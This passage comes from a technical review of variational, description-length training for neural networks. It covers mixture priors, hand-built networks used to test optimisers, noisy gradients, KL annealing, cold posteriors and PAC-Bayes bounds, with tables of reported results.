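Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, revived the mixture to shrink networks. They took networks already trained in the ordinary way and retrained them with a mixture of 17 Gaussians, or 64 for their largest network. They fixed the mean of one Gaussian at zero and gave it 99.9% of the prior probability, which pushed most weights towards zero. After retraining, they set each weight to the mean of the Gaussian that best accounted for it.

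| Network | Dataset | Error before | Error after | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.89% | 1.94% | 64 times |
| Small convolutional | MNIST | 0.88% | 0.97% | 162 times |
| 16-layer residual | CIFAR-10 | 6.48% | 8.50% | 45 times |

The error rose every time. On MNIST the increases were only 5 and 9 of the 10,000 test digits, but the CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 200 more images. That network began with 2.7 million 32-bit weights and still takes about 1,900 kbits after compression, more than 11 times the length of the raw-label code.

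These results show that a mixture prior can find a lot of repetition in trained weights. They are weaker evidence about generalisation, because Ullrich and colleagues were aiming for small networks and multiplied the penalty by 0.005. They also used exact weights, without the noise that would discourage a network from relying on precise weight values.

Ullrich and colleagues also found that narrow peaks made training difficult. The variances of the Gaussians tended to collapse to nearly zero, after which weights could no longer move from one peak to another. If this happened too early, some weights got stuck between the peaks. To keep the variances from shrinking too far, they suggested adding another prior. In *Improved Bayesian Compression*, Federici, Ullrich and Welling (2017) proposed combining the mixture with the method of Molchanov and colleagues, which removes more weights but cannot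 cluster those that remain.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

If the Gaussian prior were the main problem, replacing it should improve generalisation. To find a better prior, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues trained networks with SGD and no prior, then examined the weights (*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, 2021).

The weights departed from independent Gaussians in two ways. In fully connected networks, they were heavy-tailed, with more very large values than a Gaussian would produce. In convolutional networks, weights for neighbouring pixels in the same filter tended to be similar.

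Heavy-tailed priors encode large weights in far fewer bits than a Gaussian prior does. Suppose three priors all have a standard deviation of 1, and the sender rounds weights to the same tolerance. A weight of 10 then takes 72 more bits than a weight of 0 under a Gaussian prior, but only 20 more under a Laplace prior and 13 more under a Student prior with three degrees of freedom. So a network can have a few very large weights without a very long description. Such priors also have some theoretical support. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* proves that they allow the posterior to approach the true function at the best possible rate as data accumulate.

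Fortuin and colleagues tested the priors by sampling from the posterior, which avoids the errors of a mean-field approximation. The results depended on the architecture:

- In fully connected networks on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, heavy-tailed priors clearly reduced the test error.
- In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors generally did no better than Gaussian ones, and often did worse.
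- Gaussian priors with correlations between neighbouring pixels improved the convolutional networks, but only slightly with the standard posterior.
- On nine small regression datasets, the Student prior had the lowest error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. The samplers had not converged, so even these differences may mean little.

They concluded that no single prior is likely to suit every network and task.

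Fortuin and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field variational training, where the choice of prior made little difference. With every prior, the variational networks predicted far worse than the sampled ones, although their calibration was no worse. They suspect that the mean-field posterior approximates the exact one so badly that a better prior has little effect.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming the Gaussian prior for the failures of standard variational training, and other results agree. Blier and Ollivier got similar code lengths with several Gaussian priors, Ober and Aitchison's code length changed far more with the posterior than with the prior, and Cinquin and colleagues' improved priors did not fix the failures of their transformers. But Blundell and colleagues needed a mixture prior to match dropout on MNIST. Weight decay, the part of a Gaussian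 penalty that depends on the means, can also do harm. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer trained without weight decay reached a 55% higher best score on texts longer than those it had trained on.

However, none of these experiments tested the kind of prior that Shaw and colleagues recommend. Blundell and colleagues centred both of their Gaussians on zero, and the Gaussian, Laplace and Student priors in Fortuin and colleagues' study also have a single peak there. Such priors can shorten the descriptions of zeros or large weights, but not of a repeated value such as 0.7 or a layer that copies another. The experiments suggest that changing the shape of a single-peaked prior does little for a mean-field network, but they don't show whether a prior that gives repeated patterns shorter descriptions would help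 if training could make use of it.

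## Do optimisers miss short codes that exist?

Optimisers can miss far shorter codes than the ones they find, at least on simple tasks where researchers know what a short code looks like. Shaw and colleagues set the weights of a transformer by hand and obtained a variational code of about 870 bits. When they trained the same architecture from random weights, the code was 2.8 million bits long. Their mixture prior encodes repeated weight values in few bits, but that helps only if training reaches weights that repeat.

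### Scoring a network built by hand

When a variational penalty gives poor results, the shortest code may belong to a network that predicts badly, which is a fault in the objective, or to a good network that training never finds. Researchers can't tell which from the trained network alone, because they don't know how short the shortest code is. But if they know a good solution to the task, they can write its weights by hand and compute its code length. If that code is shorter than the trained network's, the optimiser has failed. If the trained network has the shorter code but predicts worse, the objective is at fault. The objective was at fault in this sense in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment, where the shortest code they found belonged to a network that always predicted the mean.

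Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, applied the test to weight decay. The task was to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. Their hand-built recurrent network works for any n because one memory cell counts the a's and subtracts the b's. They also trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these worked only up to n = 72.

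The two networks fit the training strings almost equally well, but the hand-built one uses weights as large as 254, which weight decay penalises heavily. With the smallest coefficient tried, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one. When Lan and colleagues replaced weight decay with the number of bits needed to write each weight as a fraction, the ranking reversed, with 3,920 for the hand-built network and 5,880 for the trained one. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar problem on other tasks, where training hand-built networks further with standard weight penalties always raised their test loss.

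Neither study used a variational code. Their bit counts jump as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise them. Shaw and colleagues' code length is differentiable, so they could test the objective and the optimiser together.

The test works only if the hand-built solution has a short code. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a related check that fits a mean-field network to the predictions of a reference posterior, then starts variational training from that network. The paper warns that the fitted network may have a large KL term. If training then moves away from that network, the optimiser may only be minimising the objective correctly.

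### Parity

Shaw and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They used 100,000 training strings of length 1 to 20 and tested on strings of length 21 to 40. Ordinary transformers can fit the short strings but tend to fail on longer ones, so the test shows whether a network has learned a general rule.

The hand-built network reads one symbol per layer and flips a stored bit whenever it reads a 1. It needs at least 40 layers for the longest test strings, and Shaw and colleagues used 42. They generated the weights with their ALTA compiler, gave each weight a very narrow posterior, and calculated the mixture prior that best suited those weights. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, learning the posterior and the mixture prior together for 50,000 steps.

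| Start and training | KL term (bits) | Data term (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random, variational with Adam | 2,810,000 | 236 | 60.4% |
| Random, variational with SGD | 2,440,000 | 158,000 | 49.6% |
| Hand-built, variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

There are two possible labels, so sending the raw labels without a network takes 1 bit per string, or 100,000 bits in total. The hand-built code is about 115 times shorter. The network trained with Adam fits the training strings perfectly, but its code is about 28 times longer than the raw labels.

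The objective therefore ranks these networks correctly, and the failure comes from the optimiser. Training left far too much information in the weights, which is the opposite of overpruning.

Training ended far from a minimum with both optimisers. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, reached a total of 2.8 million bits. Plain SGD reached a shorter total, about 2.6 million, even though its network does no better than guessing. SGD also missed a trivial solution. If every weight and the prior sit in a narrow peak at zero, the KL term is zero and each label takes 1 bit, so both terms are lower than in SGD's result.

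Variational training beat ordinary training by four points on longer strings, but this is weak evidence that the penalty helped, since neither network learned the rule. Small differences in such tests can also come from other details of training. Vasylenko and colleagues found that transformers trained for too long got worse at handling texts longer than their training examples, with or without weight decay.

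### A smaller network, and a prior with one peak

To find out what went wrong, Shaw and colleagues turned to a much simpler problem. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units had to copy four binary inputs to four outputs. Their hand-built solution has 148 weights, which take only three distinct values (20, −10 and 0), so a mixture prior with three narrow peaks can describe it in few bits. An input of 1 gives an output score of 190 and an input of 0 gives −10, which the sigmoid function turns into probabilities very close to 1 and 0.

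They trained the network from random weights with several KL coefficients. The total is the data term plus the unscaled KL term, whatever coefficient they used in training.

| Start | KL coefficient | KL term (bits) | Data term (bits) | Total (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.9 | 2,640 | 2,640 | 54% |
| Random | 0.1 | 31.9 | 1,900 | 1,930 | 63% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 337 | 100% |
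| Random | 0.001 | 288 | 54 | 342 | 100% |
| Random | 0.0001 | 298 | 51 | 349 | 100% |
| Hand-built | 0.1 | 98.7 | 0 | 98.7 | 100% |

The conclusion that weakening the penalty a hundredfold shortens the code depends on how the coefficient is scaled. In the parity experiment, each batch held 128 of the 100,000 strings, so the KL term at full weight needed a coefficient of 128/100,000, or about 0.0013. Shaw and colleagues used 0.001, which is close to the full penalty.

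The copying task has only 16 possible inputs, which were repeated to fill batches of 128. The number of examples covered by the totals isn't reported. If one batch counts as the whole dataset and the loss is a sum over it, a coefficient of 1 gives the full penalty. In that case, training with a penalty 100 times weaker found a much shorter code than training on the true objective did, which would be a clear failure of optimisation. But if the loss is an average over the batch, the full penalty has a coefficient of 1/128, or about 0.008. The row for 0.01 is then close to the true objective, and the penalties in the first two rows are far too strong. The parity scaling suggests that the loss is a sum, but it doesn't settle the question for this task.

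The hand-built code is shorter than the trained codes either way. In the three runs that solved the task, the KL term alone is more than twice the length of the entire hand-built code. If the totals cover a batch of 128, counting only the 16 distinct inputs shrinks the data terms to an eighth, but the shortest trained code is still about 238 bits. However, the raw labels for 16 inputs take only 64 bits, so sending them without a network would be shorter than even the hand-built code. The hand-built code saves bits if all 128 examples count, because their raw labels take 512 bits.

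Shaw and colleagues found that the learned prior had collapsed to a single peak, while the hand-built solution uses several narrow ones. Ten years earlier, Blundell and colleagues had a similar problem when learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent gave worse results. Their explanation was that a prior has few parameters, so it can quickly adapt to the random weights that training starts from. The KL term then penalises any weight that moves away from those poor starting values.

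This would explain the single peak, because random initial weights usually form one cluster around zero. Under the prior N(0, 1), moving a single weight from 0 to 20 adds 289 bits, nearly three times the length of the whole hand-built code. A peak in the prior at 20 would remove most of that penalty, but one is unlikely to form until some weights are already near 20.

Learning the prior sometimes works. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* learned one prior variance for each layer, using an exact formula instead of gradient steps, and did about as well as the best hand-tuned prior or better. Fitting the width of a single peak may be easier than placing several peaks correctly.

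### Noisy gradients

Drawing the weights at random adds noise to every gradient step. Programs commonly draw one set of weights for a whole batch, so an unlucky draw affects all the examples in it. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, showed why larger batches don't solve this. For N training examples and batches of M, the variance of the estimated data term is

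N² × [ V/M + (1 − 1/M) × C ]

where V is the variance of the log-likelihood for one example and C is the covariance between two examples in the same batch. The V part shrinks as the batch grows, but the C part does not.

Drawing separate weights for every example makes C zero but is very slow. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each example needs a million random numbers. The local reparameterisation trick avoids this by drawing the layer's outputs instead. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the sum entering a unit is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aᵢmᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²sᵢ², where aᵢ is the i-th input and mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its weight. The program can draw each unit's sum directly, so it needs only 1,000 random numbers per example.

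Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient in an MNIST network with batches of 1,000 examples.

| Sampling method | Top layer, 10 passes | Top layer, 100 passes | Bottom layer, 10 passes | Bottom layer, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of weights per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| Separate weights per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
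| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

The trick reduced the variance by a factor of three to six and was over 200 times faster than drawing separate weights for each example. But after 100 passes through the data, the variance was still 12 to 20 times as large as in training without weight noise.

A weight can also become so noisy that training struggles to recover it. Kingma and colleagues found that when the noise on a weight was very large relative to its mean, the gradients were so erratic that training could hardly reduce the noise again, so they capped the noise's standard deviation at the size of the mean. Without such a cap, a weight that becomes too noisy early on may stay useless even if the network later needs it.

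Shaw and colleagues did not use the trick. They drew two sets of weights per batch and found that drawing more sets gave no significant improvement, which suggests that reducing the noise by averaging would not have closed the gap. The trick also isn't exact for transformers, because it draws independent noise for each token, while a single set of weights processes every token in a string.

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* removed the sampling noise. Its method treats the sum entering each unit as Gaussian, calculates the mean and variance of the unit's output by formula, and passes these to the next layer. The paper compared this method with ordinary sampling, using ten draws per step, on nine regression datasets and networks with one small hidden layer. The deterministic method's average test log-likelihood was higher by 0.35 nats per example on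 one dataset, 0.21 on another and 0.05 on a third. On the other six, the two methods differed by no more than 0.02 nats.

Noisy gradients therefore do some harm, but they rarely explain much of the poor performance in these small networks. They may matter more in a 42-layer transformer, where noise can build up across layers.

### Starting with very little noise

If the initial posterior is wide, noise in the sampled weights can hide the effect of the inputs on the network's output, and the data term then does little to guide training. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) showed that poor initialisation can keep variational training from reaching a good solution for a long time, even on simple problems. It proposed initialising the layers one after another with Bayesian linear models.

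The more common remedy is to start with almost no noise. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends initial standard deviations a tenth or a hundredth the typical size of the means. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) starts them close to zero, so that early training resembles that of an ordinary network, and reports better accuracy with slightly worse calibration. Shaw and colleagues found that their transformer fit the data only when the initial variances were low.

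Precise weights take many bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues initialised each weight's posterior with a variance of about 0.00005 and the prior with a variance of about 1.3. At those settings, a typical weight adds 6.7 bits to the code before training begins. To shorten the code, training has to widen the posteriors of all the weights the network doesn't need or narrow the prior around them.

Adam can take a long time to bring the posterior's variances close to the prior's. It usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate in the parity experiment was at most 0.001. The parameter that sets a weight's variance started at −10 in the posterior and 1 in the prior, so closing that gap by moving only the posterior's parameter would take about 11,000 steps in the same direction. Some of the 2.8 million bits may therefore be left over from initialisation,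 although Shaw and colleagues don't report how the total changed during training.

*Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that if the noise starts small and training stops early, the noise stays small, and the method amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. Such a network may predict well even though its code is very long. Good accuracy from a variational network is therefore evidence for the description-length penalty only if the code is also short.

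### Introducing the KL term gradually

At the start of training, the random weights do little to predict the labels, so the data term pushes only weakly and inconsistently towards keeping any of them precise. The KL term pulls every weight towards the prior from the first step, and can switch off units before they have learned anything useful.

KL annealing, or warm-up, raises the KL coefficient from zero or a small value to 1 during training. Hinton and van Camp used it in 1993. According to *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), it later became standard for variational autoencoders, which learn distributions over hidden variables instead of weights. The paper describes annealing as simple and often effective but without a theoretical guarantee. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a coefficient of λ is equivalent to counting every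 training example 1/λ times. Hinton and van Camp started at 0.05, so their 105 examples initially counted as 2,100.

As *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) notes, the coefficient ends at 1, so the final objective is still the full code length. Annealing changes only which solution training reaches. It can shorten the code by giving useful weights time to develop, but in the peptide experiment it led to a longer code with better predictions. If annealing improves accuracy, comparing the code lengths with and without it shows whether it helped the optimiser or made up for a faulty objective.

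The benefits also vary with dataset size. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) raised the coefficient over the first 10% of training on small datasets, but not on large ones, because it had not helped there. With more examples, the data term is larger relative to the KL term from the start, so raising the coefficient gradually may be less necessary.

Shaw and colleagues kept the coefficient fixed in the parity experiment. They suggest trying schedules for it and optimisers that use the curvature of the loss. Natural-gradient optimisers, which account for how much each step changes the distribution over weights, are another option.

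### How far the parity result reaches

The parity experiment shows that standard training can miss a far shorter code that also generalises better, but not that the shortest code generalises. The 870-bit network only sets an upper limit on the shortest code length, and a network that ignores everything after the twentieth symbol would fit the training strings equally well. If that network had a shorter code, minimising the objective perfectly would still give poor results on longer strings. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own test.

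The task was also unusually favourable to the objective. Parity has a very short program, and the compiler produces weights with few distinct values, which suits a mixture prior. Ordinary training also failed to learn the rule, so part of the difficulty may be that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, whatever the penalty.

Nobody can write down the weights of a good image classifier, so the test can't show how much of the excess code length on CIFAR-10 comes from poor optimisation. A weaker check, which works on any dataset, is to retrain with a different schedule, starting point or KL coefficient. If this produces a shorter code for the same model and prior, the original run had not minimised its objective. Failing to find a shorter code would prove little, since every attempt might miss the same one.

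Shaw and colleagues presented their results at ICLR in 2026. No published follow-up seems to have repeated the parity test with less noisy gradients, a gradually increasing KL term or a different optimiser.

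## Why does weakening the complexity penalty improve predictions?

Researchers who train variational networks often multiply the KL term by a number well below 1 because their networks then predict better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, listed earlier variational work with KL coefficients of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, and one paper with values from 0.001 down to 0.00001. They knew of no Bayesian deep network that performed well without such an adjustment. The coefficient stays low until training stops, unlike in KL warm-up, so training never minimises the true code length.

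### Counting each label many times

With a KL coefficient of c, training minimises

c × KL term + data term

Dividing by c leaves the minimum where it is and turns the objective into

KL term + (1/c) × data term

which is the length of a message that contains every label 1/c times. With c = 0.1, information in the weights that saves one bit on the real labels counts as saving ten, so training will add up to ten bits to the description of the weights to get it.

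Suppose a network has a single weight w with prior N(0, 1), and encoding the labels takes 5(w − 1)² nats, which is smallest at w = 1. If training multiplies the complexity penalty by c, the best Gaussian posterior has mean 10/(10 + c) and variance c/(10 + c). The last column of the table adds the expected label length and the full penalty, whatever value of c was used in training. The sums use unrounded figures.

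| c | Mean | Standard deviation | Data term (nats) | KL term (nats) | True code length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 3.75 | 0.22 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 3.45 | 3.46 |

Lowering c from 1 to 0.1 cuts the code length of the labels by a factor of ten, but it doubles the KL term, so the total code grows by 0.70 nats. The exact posterior in this example is Gaussian, so the 1.65 nats at c = 1 is also the exact Bayesian code length, and no other posterior gives a shorter code.

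If training finds the minimum, lowering the penalty's weight c can't worsen any network's fit to the training labels or shorten the true code. But if a longer code predicts new labels better, something must be wrong with the model, the prior or the approximate posterior.

### Cold posteriors

To find out whether the approximation was to blame, Wenzel and colleagues replaced variational training with a sampler that aims at the exact posterior. The sampler adds random noise to each step of gradient descent, and a temperature T controls how much. Its samples come approximately from

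p_T(w) ∝ [ P(labels | inputs, w) × p(w) ]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the exact posterior. A "cold" posterior, with T below 1, is more concentrated around the weights that are most probable under the exact posterior.

They ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network and averaged the predictions of 27 networks sampled along the way. At T = 1, the average did worse than a single network trained with SGD, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and test loss, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the SGD network. They estimated that averaging infinitely many networks at T = 1 would have given a test loss of 0.341 nats per image, still worse than the cold posteriors. In a second experiment, on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

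The sampler seemed sound. On artificial data generated from the model and prior, its results closely matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and T = 1 was best, as theory requires. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10 did not remove the effect.

If this result holds for the exact posterior, it supports one explanation Blier and Ollivier suggested for their long codes, which is that the exact Bayesian code is itself longer than the prequential one.

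However, scaling the KL term by c differs slightly from cooling the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues show that scaling raises only the likelihood to the power 1/c, which is usually called tempering. Cooling raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. For a Gaussian prior, this multiplies the prior variance by T, so a cold posterior is a tempered one with a narrower prior. In the one-weight example, T = 0.1 leaves the posterior mean at 0.91 and divides the posterior variance by ten, whereas c = 0.1 moves the mean to 0.99.

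In the bits-back argument, a KL coefficient c below 1 scales down both the bits the sender uses to encode the weights and the bits the sender gets back. Variational training aimed at a cold posterior, with temperature T below 1, counts the encoding bits in full and scales down only the bits returned. Setting c = 0 therefore removes the whole penalty, while setting T = 0 removes only the returned bits and leaves the two-part code with a fixed tolerance, or weight decay.

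### Labels that carry more evidence than the model assumes

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argued that each label in a standard image dataset represents several agreeing labels, because the people who built CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous pictures. Suppose S people label every picture independently, and a picture enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each chooses label y with probability P, they all choose it with probability P^S. The label's code length is then S times as large, which is equivalent to setting c to 1/S. On artificial data built this way, the best coefficient fell roughly in line with 1/S.

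Galaxy Zoo 2 provided a test on real data because about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. Aitchison trained one network on 2,500 of the galaxies that volunteers agreed on most and another on 2,500 from the whole collection. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three for the first network but by only about 20% for the second. Both used random rotations as augmentation, so augmentation can't explain the difference.

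A test on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. About 50 people had relabelled each of its 10,000 test images, and when Aitchison trained on all these labels, most of the benefit of tempering disappeared. But the labellers agreed almost completely on most images, so using 50 labels is nearly the same as setting c to 1/50. Aitchison accepts this and replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels anyway. That may justify c = 1/50 for prediction, but it doesn't give a shorter code, because the receiver needs only one label per image.

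Augmentation may have a similar effect. Training on flipped and shifted copies of a photograph gives a network many examples, but the likelihood counts only one. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, and the cold posterior effect disappeared. They also sampled the posterior far more thoroughly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD. The table gives their results at T = 1, with 40,960 training images and no augmentation.

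| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 83.4% |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% |

Here a variational network with the full KL term beat ordinary training by three points. But the comparison favoured the variational network, because its means started from an SGD solution and its predictions averaged 50 draws. The ensemble shows that averaging alone can produce a larger gain. All four methods also scored below the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from SGD with augmentation, although that network had more training images and a different form of normalisation. Giving up augmentation to make T = 1 work is a poor choice if accuracy is the goal.

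Augmentation can't explain the film-review result, because that model didn't use any. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood on the same reviews, but they changed both the sampler and the width of the prior, so either change could explain the different result. The explanations are also compatible with one another. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and colleagues reproduced the cold posterior effect with curation alone, with augmentation alone and with the prior alone.

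A more general possibility is that the likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) surveys explanations of the effect and lists *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor et al., 2022) among the works that attribute it to the likelihood. In regression with Gaussian noise, a coefficient of c on the complexity penalty has exactly the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the assumed noise variance by c, because each label contributes its squared error divided by twice that variance to the loss. If the true variance is 0.01 and the model assumes 0.1, then c = 0.1 gives the right posterior.

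Correcting the variance is the better fix because it also shortens the code, in this case by about 1 bit per label. The new objective is a true description length with c = 1. Classification has no equally simple fix. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising both to the tenth power leaves a total of only 0.35, and rescaling them to add up to one changes the objective again.

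### The prior or the approximation?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the reason weakening the penalty improved predictions. When they drew networks from N(0, 1), a typical one assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. But weakening the penalty still helped at every prior variance they tried. Fortuin and colleagues later used heavy-tailed priors to reduce the effect in some of their sampled networks.

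For variational networks, the shape of the prior seems to matter much less than the inference method. Cheng and colleagues tested Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student priors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, without augmentation, as they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.0000001. Changing the prior hardly affected the results. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, both mean-field methods, improved markedly at low temperatures, whereas methods that train several networks together and push them to differ depended much less on temperature and often matched or beat SGD.

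Every method used the same labels, so curation can't explain why cooling helped mean-field networks so much more than the others. The two mean-field methods also performed worst even at their best temperatures, so cooling only partly offset their disadvantage. Mean-field training looks worse in these results than in Izmailov and colleagues', perhaps because Cheng and colleagues searched only a small grid of training settings.

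Odgers and colleagues explain why a mean-field posterior can need cooling even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. In linear regression, a lower temperature reduces the posterior's excess uncertainty at inputs like the training data without moving its mean. The correction can be large. In Kurle and colleagues' linear model with 1,000 weights, the mean-field posterior kept 85% of the prior's variance instead of 0.6%. The correction there requires a temperature of about 0.007 or a KL coefficient of 1/1,000.

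That coefficient makes the prediction almost exactly right but the code much longer. The part of the code length that depends on noise in the weights grows from about 113 bits to about 2,990, because all 1,000 weights must become precise. Weakening the penalty helps here because the mean-field code uses bits to specify details that don't affect the predictions. The wide-network theorem suggests the same, since counting each label 1/c times multiplies its upper bound on the KL term by 1/c.

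No single temperature corrects every prediction. Odgers and colleagues tested this on real regression datasets with 500 fixed features and found that temperatures below 1 brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones for familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs often needed a temperature above 1.

Cooling also helps where nobody has curated any labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian agents learning simplified video games by trial and error scored higher at lower temperatures. Curation therefore can't be the only reason cooling helps, which is compatible with the curation theory because Aitchison expected several causes.

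### When to trust the data less

Statisticians who study misspecified models, which cannot match the process behind the data, have often advised strengthening the penalty instead. SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen developed for misspecified linear models in 2017, raises the likelihood to a power below 1. This corresponds to a KL coefficient above 1, as in the first row of the one-weight table, and makes the posterior concentrate more slowly as data arrive.

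The two recommendations are compatible because models can be misspecified in different ways. A regression model that assumes too much noise needs c below 1, and one that assumes too little needs c above 1. Aitchison saw a similar reversal in a classifier. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, a low coefficient gave the best predictions, but as the share of randomised labels grew, its advantage shrank, and eventually coefficients near 1 did best. A low coefficient that works on a carefully cleaned benchmark may therefore worsen predictions on messier data.

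### What remains of the description length

A posterior trained with a weakened penalty still defines a valid code, whose true length is the sum of the two terms at full weight. It also fits the data as well as any available posterior with the same number of bits in its KL term, because a better fit would have lowered the training loss. Training therefore still compresses the weights, but the amount of compression now depends on c instead of being fixed by the code length alone. Researchers usually choose c with held-out data, as Cheng and colleagues recommend for the temperature. Graves had hoped that a description-length objective would make held-out data unnecessary.

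In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) keep that advantage by setting the coefficient with a formula. They multiply the data term by D/N, where D is the number of weights and N the number of examples, which is equivalent to setting c = N/D. In effect, they repeat the dataset until it has one example per weight. They aim to learn the width of the prior during training, which Blundell and colleagues had found made results worse under the ordinary objective.

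They use an approximate posterior even simpler than the usual mean-field one, with a single variance for all the weights. For a linear model with D random features and a prior variance of 1, the best posterior variance under the ordinary objective is approximately

1 / (1 + rN/D)

where r is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. With 20 examples and r = 100, this is 0.34 for 1,024 weights and 0.998 for a million, so the largest model has barely moved from the prior. Setting c = N/D changes the formula to 1/(1 + r), or about 0.01 at any size.

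Harvey and colleagues adapted a 50-layer ImageNet classifier to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It reached 28.6% accuracy when trained with the ordinary objective and 87.3% with the data-emphasised one. Better optimisation would not have fixed this, because the less accurate network scored better on the ordinary objective. The worse predictor also had the shorter code in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment.

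With all 50,000 images, the new method took 2.2 hours and an ordinary grid search over the prior widths took 88.5 hours, with comparable accuracy. The method therefore matches well-tuned ordinary training in less time, but gives little evidence that a description-length penalty improves on it. The ratio N/D also does not come from a coding argument. Harvey and colleagues support it with the linear model and experiments, and say that it needs more theoretical work.

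In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) remove the KL term altogether. They start the approximate posterior at the prior and minimise only the data term. This doesn't shrink the noise in every weight to zero, because a network with more weights than examples has many directions in weight space that don't affect its training predictions. Gradient descent leaves the noise in those directions unchanged, so the network's predictions can remain uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

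For linear regression with more weights than examples, they prove that gradient descent finds the posterior closest to the prior among all those with zero training error. Closeness is measured by 2-Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The proof requires a suitable learning rate and a particular way of representing the covariance, and they expect deep networks to behave in more complicated ways. They report results competitive with leading Bayesian methods, using little more computation than ordinary training.

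This distance penalises precision much less than a description length does. For a single weight with posterior N(m, s²) and prior N(0, 1), the squared distance is m² + (s − 1)². Narrowing s from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 3.3 bits to the KL term but only 0.17 to the squared distance, and even an exact weight adds only 1 for its precision. In regression, zero training error requires every draw of the weights to fit the labels exactly, so the posterior has no variance in the directions that the data determine. If the prior is spread out in those directions, the variational code is infinitely long. Wenger and colleagues therefore keep the distribution over weights without penalising its description length.

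## Does a shorter code guarantee better generalisation?

A shorter code does not guarantee better generalisation. Theorists have proved the weaker result that if the weights carry few bits of information about a large training set, the test error is unlikely to be much higher than the training error. This puts an upper bound on the test error, but the error can rise even as the bound falls. Even an ideal optimiser with an ideal posterior could therefore find a short code for a network that predicts badly.

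### A ceiling on test error

The theorems that link the KL term to test error are PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In one common version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected test error ≤ training error + √[ (KL + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n) ]

Both errors are fractions of misclassified examples, averaged over draws of the weights from the approximate posterior q. KL is the KL term in nats, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that an unrepresentative training set makes the bound false. The bound assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, and that the prior doesn't depend on the training labels. It holds for every q at once, so it applies regardless of the training method.

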